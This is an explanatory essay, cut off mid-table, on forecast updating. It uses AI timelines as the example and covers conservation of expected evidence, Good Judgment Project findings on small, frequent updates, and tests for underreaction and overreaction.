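# Small, frequent forecast updates and the case for updating fully now on AI timelines

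## What "update fully now" means and what probability theory requires

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence of some stated level will arrive. Forecasters give it as a probability by a date ("40% by 2035"), an expected date, or a median date, by which they think arrival is as likely as not. They revise these forecasts as evidence comes in, and some have recently revised in the same direction several times in a row. The AI Futures Project, which publishes such forecasts, moved its dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and earlier once more in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

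Suppose a forecaster has shortened her AI timeline four times in three years and expects to shorten it again. Critics will say that if she can predict where her forecast will end up, she should move it there today, which is what "updating fully now" means. Her defenders will reply that frequent small revisions are a mark of good forecasting, and they can cite tournament research in which the most accurate forecasters worked that way. Probability theory resolves part of this disagreement, but less than either side tends to assume.

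### The rule

The argument treats a probability as a degree of belief. "40% by 2035" states how strongly a person expects the event given what she knows, and someone with other information may reasonably give another number. Bayes' rule fixes how the number should change when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The left side is the probability of H after the forecaster learns E. On the right, P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. Evidence that is more likely if H is true than if H is false raises the probability of H, and a bigger difference raises it more.

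Researchers grade such numbers with the Brier score. It adds up the squared gaps between the probability a forecaster gave each outcome and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the other. Someone who said 60% for an event that then happened scores (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.72. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.5. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports q can expect a score of 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

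The rule behind the demand to update fully now concerns forecasts of one's own forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and on reasoning, named it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Mathematicians had long known it as the law of total expectation or of iterated expectations, as the LessWrong wiki entry on the rule notes. The derivation is short. H can be true together with E or without it, so

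P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The second line rewrites each term of the first. P(H | E) and P(H | not E) are the two probabilities the forecaster might hold after looking, and P(E) and P(not E) are her chances of ending up with each. Today's probability therefore equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighted by their chances. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay moved P(H) to the other side, which gives the form most useful here:

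[P(H | E) − P(H)] × P(E) + [P(H | not E) − P(H)] × P(not E) = 0

The expected change in a forecaster's probability is zero, so if the forecaster is nearly sure of seeing favourable evidence, the probability can rise only a little when that evidence appears and must fall much further if it does not.

This holds only under certain conditions. H has to be a fixed proposition, such as "AI by 2035", and not one like "AI within ten years", whose deadline moves as time passes. The average is over what the forecaster thinks possible today, so a historian who already knows the answer will often see that old forecasts moved steadily towards it, without any rule having been broken. The later forecasts also have to be ones she would endorse. If she expects to shorten her timeline next spring only because she will be influenced by hype, she has no reason to shorten it now.

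### The argument for moving at once

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will reach some level by 2035. She also thinks there is a four-in-five chance that her forecast will be 50% a year from now, and a one-in-five chance that it will be 30%. The average of those is 46%, so by her own account she should already say 46%, rather than 40% or the 50% she thinks most likely. She doesn't need a new experiment or model release to make this correction. If she were certain of reaching 50%, she would have to say 50% now. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, where he says that if you know today what you will learn later, you can learn it today.

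People often compare forecasts to market prices. If traders knew that a share price would rise on average, they would have bid it up already, so a forecast that is expected to rise resembles a mispriced share. Waiting to update also worsens the forecaster's expected score. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports a probability 20 percentage points below what she believes can expect to lose 0.08 on that question. Meanwhile, anyone planning a career or a budget around her forecast is using a number she knows is out of date.

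Yudkowsky has given a more personal reason. Looking back at his views on AI around 2001, he described conceding first a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%. Because each concession was small, none of them forced him to rethink the plans he had built on the old belief. This reason concerns human habits and does not follow from the rule, but it explains some of the impatience with gradual change.

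The remark quoted most often in this dispute shows that impatience. In April 2022, the forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, moved about five years earlier on a question about a weak form of artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky responded that being a slightly better Bayesian means spending your life "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", having jumped ahead of them six years before, so that your own beliefs can follow "a random epistemic walk". He wondered whether it would be saner to have Metaculus forecast what its own forecast would be three years later. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) quoted the remark and objected that Yudkowsky had not published the scored forecasts that would let anyone check whether he had been ahead.

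Commenters disagree about what he was claiming. One thought he was complaining only that recent advances in machine learning surprised Metaculus forecasters more than they should have. Another replied that the remark was about updating in general. One case prompted the remark, but it refers to a whole life spent watching other people, so it is hard to read as being about that case alone. A third commenter accepted part of the criticism. He thought predictable updating is perhaps twice as likely from sluggish forecasters as from correct ones, though he admitted he had made up the ratio, so a steady trend is some evidence of sluggishness. But he rejected the claim that forecasts should follow a random walk. The rule makes a sequence of forecasts a *martingale*, a process whose average next value equals its present one, and many martingales look very different from a walk with even odds of a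 step up or down.

Yudkowsky's earlier advice in *Update Yourself Incrementally* (2007) is consistent with the remark, though it sounds quite different. He tells readers to move a belief down a little for each bit of contrary evidence, up a little for each bit of support, and then wait for more. He is arguing against debaters who think one awkward fact would destroy a theory. If a coin lands heads 95% of the time, one toss in twenty will look like evidence against that hypothesis, and a believer can concede this without giving up the hypothesis. Weak evidence deserves a small update, and the essay restates the rule that the average of the updates still to come should be zero. Near the end, he describes a belief that drifts downward through many small disappointments until its owner sees where the evidence is heading and gives it up, but he does not explain how the owner tells that moment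 from an ordinary run of bad luck.

### Why a predictable direction can be coherent

Carlsmith is sympathetic to updating early, but he calls it a misconception that updates should never have a predictable direction. Gregory Lewis, a writer on forecasting, has argued this at length. He thinks people move too quickly from "my forecast should equal the average of my later forecasts" to "I should be as likely to go up as down". The rule constrains only the average, so a forecast can be likely to rise a little if it also has a small chance of falling a lot.

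His main example is the 2022 French presidential election. He imagines that in January 2022 he gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election, as the Metaculus crowd did at the time. Favourable news might raise his forecast to 63%, and unfavourable news might lower it to 54%. If favourable news has a two-in-three chance and unfavourable news a one-in-three chance, the average is (2/3 × 63) + (1/3 × 54) = 42 + 18 = 60. His forecast will probably rise, as he expects, but 60% is still the correct number today.

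News he expected still changes his forecast because he was not certain it would come. By Bayes' rule, his figures imply that the news comes out favourable 70% of the time if Macron is going to win and about 62% of the time if Macron is going to lose. Favourable news is common either way, so seeing it raises his forecast by three points, while not seeing it is rarer and lowers the forecast by six.

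Lewis draws the general lesson that, all else equal, a forecaster who leans towards an outcome should expect later evidence to lean the same way, because she thinks it will probably come from a world where that outcome happens. This tendency can be slight. If the next poll has a 70% chance of pointing to the true winner, whoever that is, a forecaster who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning has only a 54% chance of raising that forecast. The direction she should expect to move depends at least as much on the kind of evidence coming as on her present forecast.

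Questions with a deadline show this best. Suppose an event that could happen at any time, such as the death of a head of state, has a 10% chance of happening in each of the next five years. The probability that it happens before the deadline is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. After one year without the event, the probability falls to 34%, then to 27%, 19% and 10% in later years. The forecaster is 90% sure that her forecast will be lower in a year, but she has no reason to lower it now. There is also a 10% chance that it will rise to 100%, so her expected forecast is 0.9 × 34.4 + 0.1 × 100, or 41%. If she anticipated the decline by going straight to zero, her expected Brier score would worsen from 0.48 to 0.82.

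For an AI timeline, this effect lowers the probability of arrival by a given date, so it cannot by itself justify a forecaster who keeps raising hers, but the reverse effect can. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, an essay about growing worry over AI, describes a person who expects catastrophe unless somebody finds a way to make AI safe. Her worry rises slightly with each period that passes without a solution, and would fall sharply if a credible one appeared. The same can happen with timelines. For example, a forecaster might think AI will arrive by the end of a five-year period unless progress hits a lasting barrier, and give such a barrier an 8% chance each year. She starts at 66% and, as long as no barrier appears, moves to 72%, 78%, 85% and 92%. She thought each of these increases very likely in advance, but had no reason to make any of them earlier.

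The essay grants that other beliefs do call for a full update at once. Someone who held long timelines because of one specific obstacle should not shorten them a year at a time after the obstacle is gone. A commenter on the essay adds that a steady trend may come from counting the same evidence repeatedly, a possibility the critics rarely mention. For example, a person might update each time another acquaintance announces a change of mind, even though the same argument persuaded all of them. She has then already moved too far, and extrapolating the trend would make the error worse.

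Lewis points out that many quantities have a hard minimum on one side and a long tail on the other, such as the value of a young company, where the expected value will usually drift down towards failure and occasionally rise sharply. An expected arrival date with a long tail of late possibilities can likewise move slightly earlier most of the time and occasionally move much later. The rule applies to expected dates but not to medians, which many forecasters publish. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of arrival in 2030, 30% in 2036 and 30% in 2060, so the median is 2036. If next year's evidence will show whether 2060 is the true date, there is a 70% chance that the median moves to 2030 and a 30% chance that it moves to 2060. The average of those later medians is 2039, three years after the current median, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

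### Size, direction and average change

People in this dispute keep confusing the size of an update, its likely direction, and whether the expected change is zero. The rule applies only to the last. The cases below vary the three separately, with rounded figures.

| Forecast today | Possible next forecasts | Likelier direction | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, election favourite | 63% (2 in 3) or 54% (1 in 3) | Up | 0 |
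| 41%, event possible at any time before a deadline | 34% (9 in 10) or 100% (1 in 10) | Down | 0 |
| 50%, before a nearly decisive test | 90% (1 in 2) or 10% (1 in 2) | Neither | 0 |
| 40%, forecaster who expects to shorten | 50% (4 in 5) or 30% (1 in 5) | Up | +6 points |

Small updates can still violate probability theory. If a forecaster raises her probability by one point a week for a year, and knew all along that she would, her forecast was wrong every week until the last. Large swings don't in themselves violate probability theory, and predicting that they will happen takes little skill. A commenter on Jotto999's essay gave an 80% chance that the Metaculus median for general AI would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later; both moves happened.

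Holding a view before the consensus moves to it also doesn't prove much about a forecaster's skill. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated consensus forecasts 90% and a rival forecasts 99%. Nine of the events happen and one does not. The rival seems to have been ahead of the consensus on nine of the questions, but his average Brier score is worse, at 0.196 against 0.180.

A forecaster's record over many questions can show whether she is holding back. Events she puts at 80% should happen about 80% of the time, whether 80% was her first forecast or her tenth. If her early forecasts pass that test but her later ones are consistently underconfident, she is updating too slowly. Forecasting tournaments can provide such a record because they include hundreds of resolved questions, but one person's revisions to a single AI timeline can't.

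## What the Good Judgment research found about small, frequent updates

The tournament evidence for small, frequent updates comes mostly from the Good Judgment Project, which Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led. From 2011 to 2015, it competed against four other teams in a forecasting contest run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The teams gave probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and by 78% in the second. Each season the project gave the name "superforecasters" to its most accurate 2% and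 put them in teams for the following season. About 70% of them kept that rank from one year to the next, which luck alone would not produce.

Volunteers could revise a forecast at any time until the question closed. The project carried each forecast forward, scored it every day and averaged the daily scores, so a forecaster who switched to a more accurate forecast early scored better than one who made the same change a month later. Volunteers who answered at least 25 questions received gift certificates worth $150 or $250, but no payment depended on accuracy or updating.

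### The advice in *Superforecasting*

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner presented the project to general readers in *Superforecasting* (2015). The fourth commandment in the book's appendix, *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, is to strike the right balance between underreacting and overreacting to evidence. Tetlock and Gardner write that the best forecasters tend to update incrementally, often moving from 40% to 35% or from 60% to 65%. They add that superforecasters "also know how to jump", changing their estimates fast when a signal is diagnostic. Good Judgment, the forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, publishes a shorter version of the commandment that omits both the small steps and the jumps.

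Bayes' rule explains how the same person can make both small and large updates. A forecaster should move from 40% to 35% when the evidence is about 1.2 times as likely if the event won't happen as if it will. If the evidence is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, the forecaster should go from 40% to 73% in one step. *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, a review of the book, reports Tetlock's suggestion that superforecasters can make these occasional big updates because they are not tied to their earlier forecasts.

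Tetlock and Gardner don't explain in this commandment how to recognise a diagnostic signal. They ask whether an article criticising North Korea in the official Chinese press means that China is about to put pressure on Pyongyang or only that an editor made an odd decision, but they don't answer. A commenter on an online transcript of the appendix complained that most of the commandments tell readers to balance two extremes without giving enough context to find the balance. The complaint seems fair for this commandment.

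Researchers who measured the updates of 175 superforecasters found an average of 11 percentage points. Some readers also take a figure of 3.5 points from the book and describe it as the average, but *SuperForecasting*, a set of reader's notes, gives that figure only as an example of a small change.

Still, small differences in a forecast can carry information. Mellers tested this by rounding people's forecasts and scoring them again. Superforecasters lost accuracy even when she rounded to the nearest 5 points, while ordinary forecasters lost little when she rounded to the nearest 20, according to a passage of the book quoted in the Slate Star Codex post *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*. Kokotajlo repeated the 5-point figure and later added that the right one may be 10, which would leave less support for updates of two or three points.

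### Measuring how people update

Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that forecasters who revised more often tended to be more accurate, and Chang and colleagues examined the same relationship in 2016. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ranked the number of predictions a person makes on a question second among the factors that correlate with accuracy, behind past performance. But someone who revises often may move a little or a lot each time. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, were the first to test how the size of updates relates to accuracy.

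The Good Judgment researchers recorded how often each forecaster changed her estimate, how far she moved it, and how often she re-entered the same estimate, which they called a confirmation. Suppose she gives a 25% chance that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by a certain date. She later re-enters 25%, then changes it to 45%, and then to 9%. She has made three forecasts and one confirmation, and her average update is 28 percentage points, the mean of 20 and 36.

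The main sample was 515 people who worked alone and had revised a forecast on at least ten questions. The average person attempted 113 of the 481 questions and made 2.0 forecasts on each, counting the first, so people typically revised a forecast once. The average update was 20 points. The "small, frequent" updaters therefore updated often only in comparison with people who rarely revised at all.

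The researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured her updating habits on one half, and used them to predict her accuracy on the other. If they had used the same questions for both, a lucky first forecast could have produced both a small revision and a good score. They repeated the split 50 times. Because people chose which questions to answer, the researchers also compared each forecaster with others on the same question. The habits were stable, with correlations between halves of 0.98 for update frequency and 0.79 for update size, compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

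To show the pattern simply, the researchers split the sample at the median update frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and the median step size (19 points). Lower Brier scores mean more accurate forecasts.

| Habit | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent updates | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent updates | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
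| Small, infrequent updates | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent updates | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Calibration error measures the gap between the probabilities people gave and how often the events happened. Discrimination measures how well their forecasts separated the events that happened from those that didn't. The Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination, plus a term for question difficulty that was the same for all four groups. The best and worst groups' Brier scores differ by 0.140, and 0.119 of that comes from discrimination. Someone who stayed near 50% and changed her forecast slightly each week would discriminate badly, so the people in the top group can't have been merely timid.

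A regression that took account of all three habits gave a similar result. It predicted a score of 0.36 for an untrained forecaster with average habits, improving to 0.33 if her updates averaged 10 points and worsening to 0.39 if they averaged 31. Frequency mattered about as much, with a predicted 0.33 for someone who made 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 for someone who made 1.1. Unlike making small changes, frequently confirming a forecast by re-entering the old number was associated with slightly worse scores.

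When the researchers added each person's past accuracy to the regression, the coefficient on step size fell by about three-quarters. Most of the information step size gives about a forecaster is therefore also in her track record. Atanasov and colleagues wanted a sign of skill for people with no track record yet, such as newly hired analysts, and step size can still serve as one.

Superforecasters updated more often and in smaller steps than the main sample. Once in their teams, they made 5.1 forecasts per question, against 2.0 in the main sample, and their average update was 11 points, against 20. Multiplying averages is crude, but about four revisions of 11 points add up to more total movement than one revision of 20. Among superforecasters, smaller updates were associated with better scores as strongly as in the main sample. The association between update frequency and better scores was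 weaker and no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that extra revisions help less, and perhaps do harm, once people already revise often. Superforecasters had also all received training and could discuss questions with teammates, so their updating habits alone don't explain their advantage.

### Why small steps go with accuracy

To find out where the advantage came from, Atanasov and colleagues compared each person's first forecast on a question with their last. Forecasters who updated in small steps were more accurate mainly in their first forecasts. Someone whose steps were one standard deviation smaller than average had first forecasts 0.12 points better on the study's standardized scale, but last forecasts only 0.04 better. Update frequency was unrelated to the accuracy of first forecasts but was the best predictor of accurate last ones, with a difference of 0.18.

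Suppose the answer to a question turns out to be no. One forecaster starts at 15% and goes to 10% and then 5%. Another starts at 60%, reads more, and drops to 20%. The second forecaster's update was 40 points because her first forecast was bad. If she had moved only 5 points, as the first forecaster did each time, she would have gone to 55% and scored much worse.

People who updated often logged in more, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness. People who updated in small steps didn't exceed others on any of these measures, but they scored higher on tests of reasoning. In *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, published in Scientific American, Atanasov compares the frequent updaters to Aesop's tortoise and the small-step updaters to the hare, and says the best forecasters combine the strengths of both.

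None of the study's three measures records the direction of updates, which matters when people cite it to defend gradual change. A forecaster who climbs from 10% to 60% in ten five-point steps counts as a small-step updater, just like one who moves between 40% and 45% all year. In the tournament, a small step usually meant that the previous forecast had been about right. But the climbing forecaster's first forecast was 50 points from her last, so the study's explanation for why small steps go with accuracy does not fit her.

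### What if everyone had moved more, or less?

The comparison between forecasters doesn't show whether any of them would have done better with larger or smaller updates. Atanasov and colleagues simulated this by rescaling every update in each person's actual sequence of forecasts, using scales from 70% to 130% of the original size. In the Assad example, the sequence 25%, 45%, 9% becomes 25%, 51%, 4% at 130% and 25%, 39%, 14% at 70%. They then scored the last forecast in each altered sequence.

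Shrinking everyone's updates worsened scores by up to 4%. Enlarging them by 20–30% improved scores, but only by 0.3% on average. The researchers then looked for the best adjustment for each person and found that 65% would have scored better with larger updates, 25% with smaller ones, and 10% with neither. The median forecaster's best adjustment was a 10% increase. People who already made small updates would have gained slightly more from enlarging them, about 0.7%.

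So on this test the typical forecaster underreacted slightly, although another test in the same paper, which measures total movement, suggested that forecasters moved too much. Correcting the underreaction improved accuracy by a tiny amount compared with the differences between forecasters. In this part of the analysis, small-step updaters had an average Brier score of 0.22 and large-step updaters 0.29, and no rescaling came close to closing that gap.

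Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that advising forecasters to make small updates would improve their forecasts. In their view, the best forecasters made small updates because they judged, usually correctly, that their earlier forecasts needed little change, not because they were holding back. A person who deliberately limits herself to five points at a time copies the habit without the accurate starting forecast that made it appropriate.

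The simulation doesn't show whether forecasters should update fully now, either. It made each revision larger but kept the first forecast and the date of every revision the same. To learn whether updating immediately helps, the researchers would have had to ask volunteers how they expected their forecasts to change.

### The training experiment

In one experiment within the project, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants at the start of each season to an hour of training in probability and forecasting. It taught them to find base rates (how often similar things have happened before), combine conflicting sources, and revise when new information arrived. The training improved accuracy by roughly 8–10% in each of the four seasons. As Atanasov notes in his Scientific American article, the materials never explicitly told people to make smaller updates, but trained forecasters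 did. Their updates averaged 19 points, against 22 for the others, which the paper reports as a 12% difference. They also updated about 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers then estimated how much of the training's accuracy gain came through these changes in habit. They attributed 29% of it to smaller updates (95% confidence interval 9% to 55%) and 17% to more frequent updates, though the interval for the second estimate included zero.

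The 29% figure is weaker than experimental evidence that smaller updates improve accuracy, because the researchers randomized the training but not the size of updates. They can say with some confidence that training improved accuracy and made updates smaller. To say that the smaller updates caused part of the improvement, they have to assume that nothing else affected both, and their own results suggest that learning to start from a base rate probably did. Someone who starts from a base rate makes a better first forecast, which improves her score and leaves her less to correct, so her updates would be smaller even if their size had no effect on accuracy.

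Another result from the project makes this more plausible. Trained forecasters could tag each forecast with the part of the training they had used. Forecasts tagged "comparison classes", the lesson on base rates, had an average Brier score of 0.17, while those with the next best tag averaged 0.26, according to AI Impacts' account of Chang and colleagues. Forecasters chose their own tags and may have used base rates more often on easier questions, so this result is only suggestive.

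The sample is also a problem because it includes only people who revised forecasts on at least ten questions, and training seems to make people revise more. Some trained forecasters may have met that threshold only because of the training, while similar untrained people fell short. If so, the two groups were not fully comparable. Atanasov and colleagues write that training made people update in smaller increments, "which in turn boosted accuracy." Their evidence doesn't establish that causal claim, which is also hard to reconcile with the simulation, where smaller increments reduced accuracy.

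### The kind of questions people answered

Half of the tournament's questions lasted 81 days or less, and the average was 110 days. Over a few months, a well-informed forecaster may know most of what she needs at the start, and little may happen to justify a large change in her forecast. AI Impacts points out that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so five years ahead, and that the project's results may not apply to technological progress.

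Atanasov and colleagues expect small updates to be a less reliable sign of skill in areas where a single piece of evidence can be very informative. In clinical trials, for example, data arrive in a few highly informative releases, and in sports, one event can change a game. They doubt that the gradual pace of politics explains their findings, because the forecasting questions also covered sudden upheavals such as the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis.

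The mix of outcomes may matter more. On 73% of the questions, forecasters were asked whether something would happen by a certain date, and it didn't. A forecaster could do well on these by starting low and lowering her number a little as the deadline approached, as in the earlier example of an event that could happen at any time. She would make small, frequent and accurate updates with hardly any news. If the event does happen, the question closes, and the jump to 100% may never enter the data.

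The researchers separately analysed the remaining questions, where something changed or timing was irrelevant. Only 165 people had answered enough of them. Smaller steps were still associated with better scores, but the coefficient was 0.028, about a third of the 0.087 found on the status-quo questions, and was not statistically significant. The smaller sample makes the estimate less certain but doesn't explain why the coefficient shrank. Atanasov and colleagues say in their main text that step size was significant in every check, but their appendix contradicts this. Update frequency was still just significant, with a coefficient nearly as large as on the status-quo questions. The evidence that accurate forecasters take small steps is therefore weakest on the questions that include every event that happened before its deadline.

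## How underreaction and overreaction are measured, and when each occurs

A five-point update is too small if the evidence warranted ten points and too large if it warranted two. In a laboratory, researchers can calculate what the evidence warranted because they designed the experiment. Nobody can do that for a question about Syria or AI, so *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proposes a test that needs only the forecasts.

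### Belief movement and the fall in uncertainty

Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability over time. Augenblick and Rabin compare it with the fall in the forecaster's uncertainty, which they define as p(1 − p) for a probability p. Uncertainty is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If she starts at p and will eventually learn the answer, she should expect total movement of p(1 − p), because her uncertainty will end at zero.

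Their simplest example is the probability that two fair coins both land heads, which starts at 25% and changes after each toss.

| Tosses | Probability | Belief movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

In the second row, the changes are 25 and 50 percentage points, and their squares are 1/16 and 4/16. The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75, although no single outcome has movement of exactly 3/16.

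The result follows from conservation of expected evidence. When a probability changes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, and the average q must equal p, so the right-hand side averages zero. The right-hand side also shows which errors the test detects. Movement is too high if probabilities tend to move back towards 50%, and too low if they tend to continue towards 0% or 100%. A forecaster who overreacts moves too far and later has to reverse, which adds movement. One who underreacts delays part of each change, and several small changes in the same direction add up to less squared movement than one large change.

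A forecaster can make some of these errors and still be well calibrated. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who forgets all earlier evidence and bases each forecast on the latest signal alone. Events she puts at 75% happen 75% of the time, so she is well calibrated, but her forecast swings back and forth without becoming more certain.

### What the test implies about step size

A forecaster who starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25 by the time they learn the answer. One jump to certainty produces all of it, while a one-point step produces only 0.0001, so a forecaster who always moves one point at a time will need 2,500 steps on average. Thomas Kwa made this calculation in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a discussion of how often people should change their probability of an AI catastrophe. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, 2,500 steps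 is four or five a week. A forecaster who starts at 20% or 80% will need 1,600 steps on average.

Commenters objected that one-point steps were an arbitrary choice. With ten-point steps, a forecast that starts at 50% takes an average of 25 steps to reach 0% or 100%. Evidence also tends to arrive in bursts, and sometimes hardly at all. One critic imagined a catastrophe that could happen without warning at any time in the next ten years. The forecast would fall by about a tenth of a point in a typical week and make one enormous jump if the catastrophe happened. Kwa replied that share prices move in bursts too, yet the S&P 500 index often moves 1% in a week. Kwa and the critic agreed that some reasonable models imply a one-point change in most weeks and others don't. They also advised against consciously trying to make such changes.

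Most of the 2,500 steps cancel out, since 50 steps would be enough if they all went the same way. The test therefore applies to stepwise shortening, where the steps do all go the same way. Suppose a forecaster goes from 50% to 100% in ten upward steps of five points. Her total movement is 10 × 0.05², or 0.025, a tenth of what she should have expected at the start. A rational forecaster moving five points at a time would take 100 steps on average, many of them backwards. If most of her questions follow the ten-step pattern, she is underreacting. Events she puts at 70% must be happening much more than 70% of the time, and she could have moved sooner.

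### What the test can't show

A single smooth run of forecasts doesn't prove underreaction. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, with a small chance of one each day and a 50% chance of getting through the whole campaign without one. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises his probability of winning. If he gets through a 100-day campaign, the forecast rises from 50% to 100% with total movement of about 0.003. A rational observer's forecast will follow this path half the time. In the other half, a gaffe drops the forecast to zero from 50% or higher, which brings the average movement up to 0.25.

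Excessive movement is easier to establish from a single question. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.1. Researchers need many questions to detect too little movement. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters had a mild tendency to underreact, which the test detected in 13% of samples with ten questions and 63% of samples with a hundred.

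The test can also give the wrong result on questions that are still open. If a forecaster moves from 10% to 50% in eight five-point steps, her movement is only 0.02, but her uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The test counts this as excess movement of 0.18, which is normally a sign of overreaction. Yet a forecaster who regularly climbs this way is underreacting, because her early forecasts were too low. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a drift towards a particular answer.

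Probabilities have a fixed scale from 0 to 1, but a five-year change in an expected date may be large or small depending on how uncertain the forecaster was. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for some rational forecaster. The test works for expected dates if the researcher also knows the variance, because expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance. Suppose someone moves her expected arrival date five years earlier on four occasions, which gives squared movement of 4 × 25 = 100. If her original forecast had a standard deviation of 10 years, its variance was also 100, so this is as much movement as she should have expected before AI arrives. If the standard deviation was 20 years, the variance was 400, so this is only a quarter of the movement she should have expected. Readers can't tell which case applies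 if she publishes only her expected dates.

### Tournament forecasters moved too much

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to Good Judgment Project forecasts made from 2011 to 2014 by 3,408 people on 291 events. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, and 64% of the forecasters moved too much. The tendency was fairly stable. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

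Careless reporting would also increase movement, since a random error in one forecast adds a change that the next forecast reverses. But to explain the whole excess, errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points when the true belief was 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. For comparison, they found that prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, or about 1% when they excluded very small trades.

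Atanasov and colleagues ran a version of the test on their main sample. Average excess movement per question was 0.006 for forecasters who made small updates, which was not clearly different from zero, and 0.074 for those who made large updates. Frequent updating didn't seem to cause excess movement, since the average was 0.024 for frequent updaters and 0.044 for infrequent updaters.

Larger steps add to movement by definition, which partly explains the gap between the small-step and large-step groups. The small-step group's closeness to zero is more informative. If those forecasters had generally held back part of each update, their movement should have fallen short of the benchmark, but it didn't. An average near zero could still include some people who moved too little and others who moved too much.

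This result and the simulation in which 65% of forecasters would have scored better with larger updates can both be true, because the simulation scored only the last forecast on each question, while the movement test counts every change along the way. A forecaster can move too much overall and still end too far from the answer. Suppose she goes from 50% to 80%, 40%, 70% and then 30%, and the answer turns out to be no. Including the final drop to zero, her movement is 0.59, more than twice the 0.25 she should have expected. Yet enlarging each of her updates by 30% would have improved her last forecast from 30% to 24%.

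Overconfident first forecasts can have the same effect. A forecaster who starts at 90% should expect movement of only 0.09. If such events happen 60% of the time and she learns each answer in one step, her average movement will be 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33, even though she never overreacts to news. When the event is not going to happen, she may instead drop to 40% first and then to zero once she learns the answer. Her movement on that question is 0.41, well above 0.09, and the simulation will correctly show that a larger update would have helped. The 20% excess is therefore good evidence that the forecasts were not fully rational, but weaker evidence that forecasters overreacted to news.

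### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Early laboratory research on this question found underreaction. In the usual experiment, participants know that one bag contains mostly red chips and another mostly blue, and they estimate the probability that the experimenter is drawing from the mostly red bag. If the bags are 70% and 30% red, and twelve draws produce eight red chips and four blue, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 97%. People usually give a much lower figure. They update in the right direction but not far enough, which the psychologist Ward Edwards (1968) called conservatism.

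Later work showed that the error depends on the situation. Massey and Wu (2005) asked people to judge whether the process producing a series of signals had changed, as an investor might ask whether a run of bad results means a company has begun to decline. People underreacted most when changes were common and the signals were precise, and overreacted most when changes were rare and the signals were noisy. Massey and Wu argue that people focus too much on the signal and too little on the system producing it. A noisy signal from a stable system should get little weight, but people give it nearly as much as they would in other settings.

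In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) found a similar pattern by varying how informative a single signal was. They told 500 participants that a computer had chosen one of two card decks with equal probability, then showed them one card from it. One deck had more diamonds and the other more spades, and the proportions varied to give 16 signal strengths. For example, if one deck was 60% diamonds and the other was 60% spades, the correct probability that a diamond came from the first deck was 60%.

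Participants overreacted when this accuracy was below about 64% and underreacted when it was above. The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers implies the following averages:

| Correct probability after seeing the card | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 83% |

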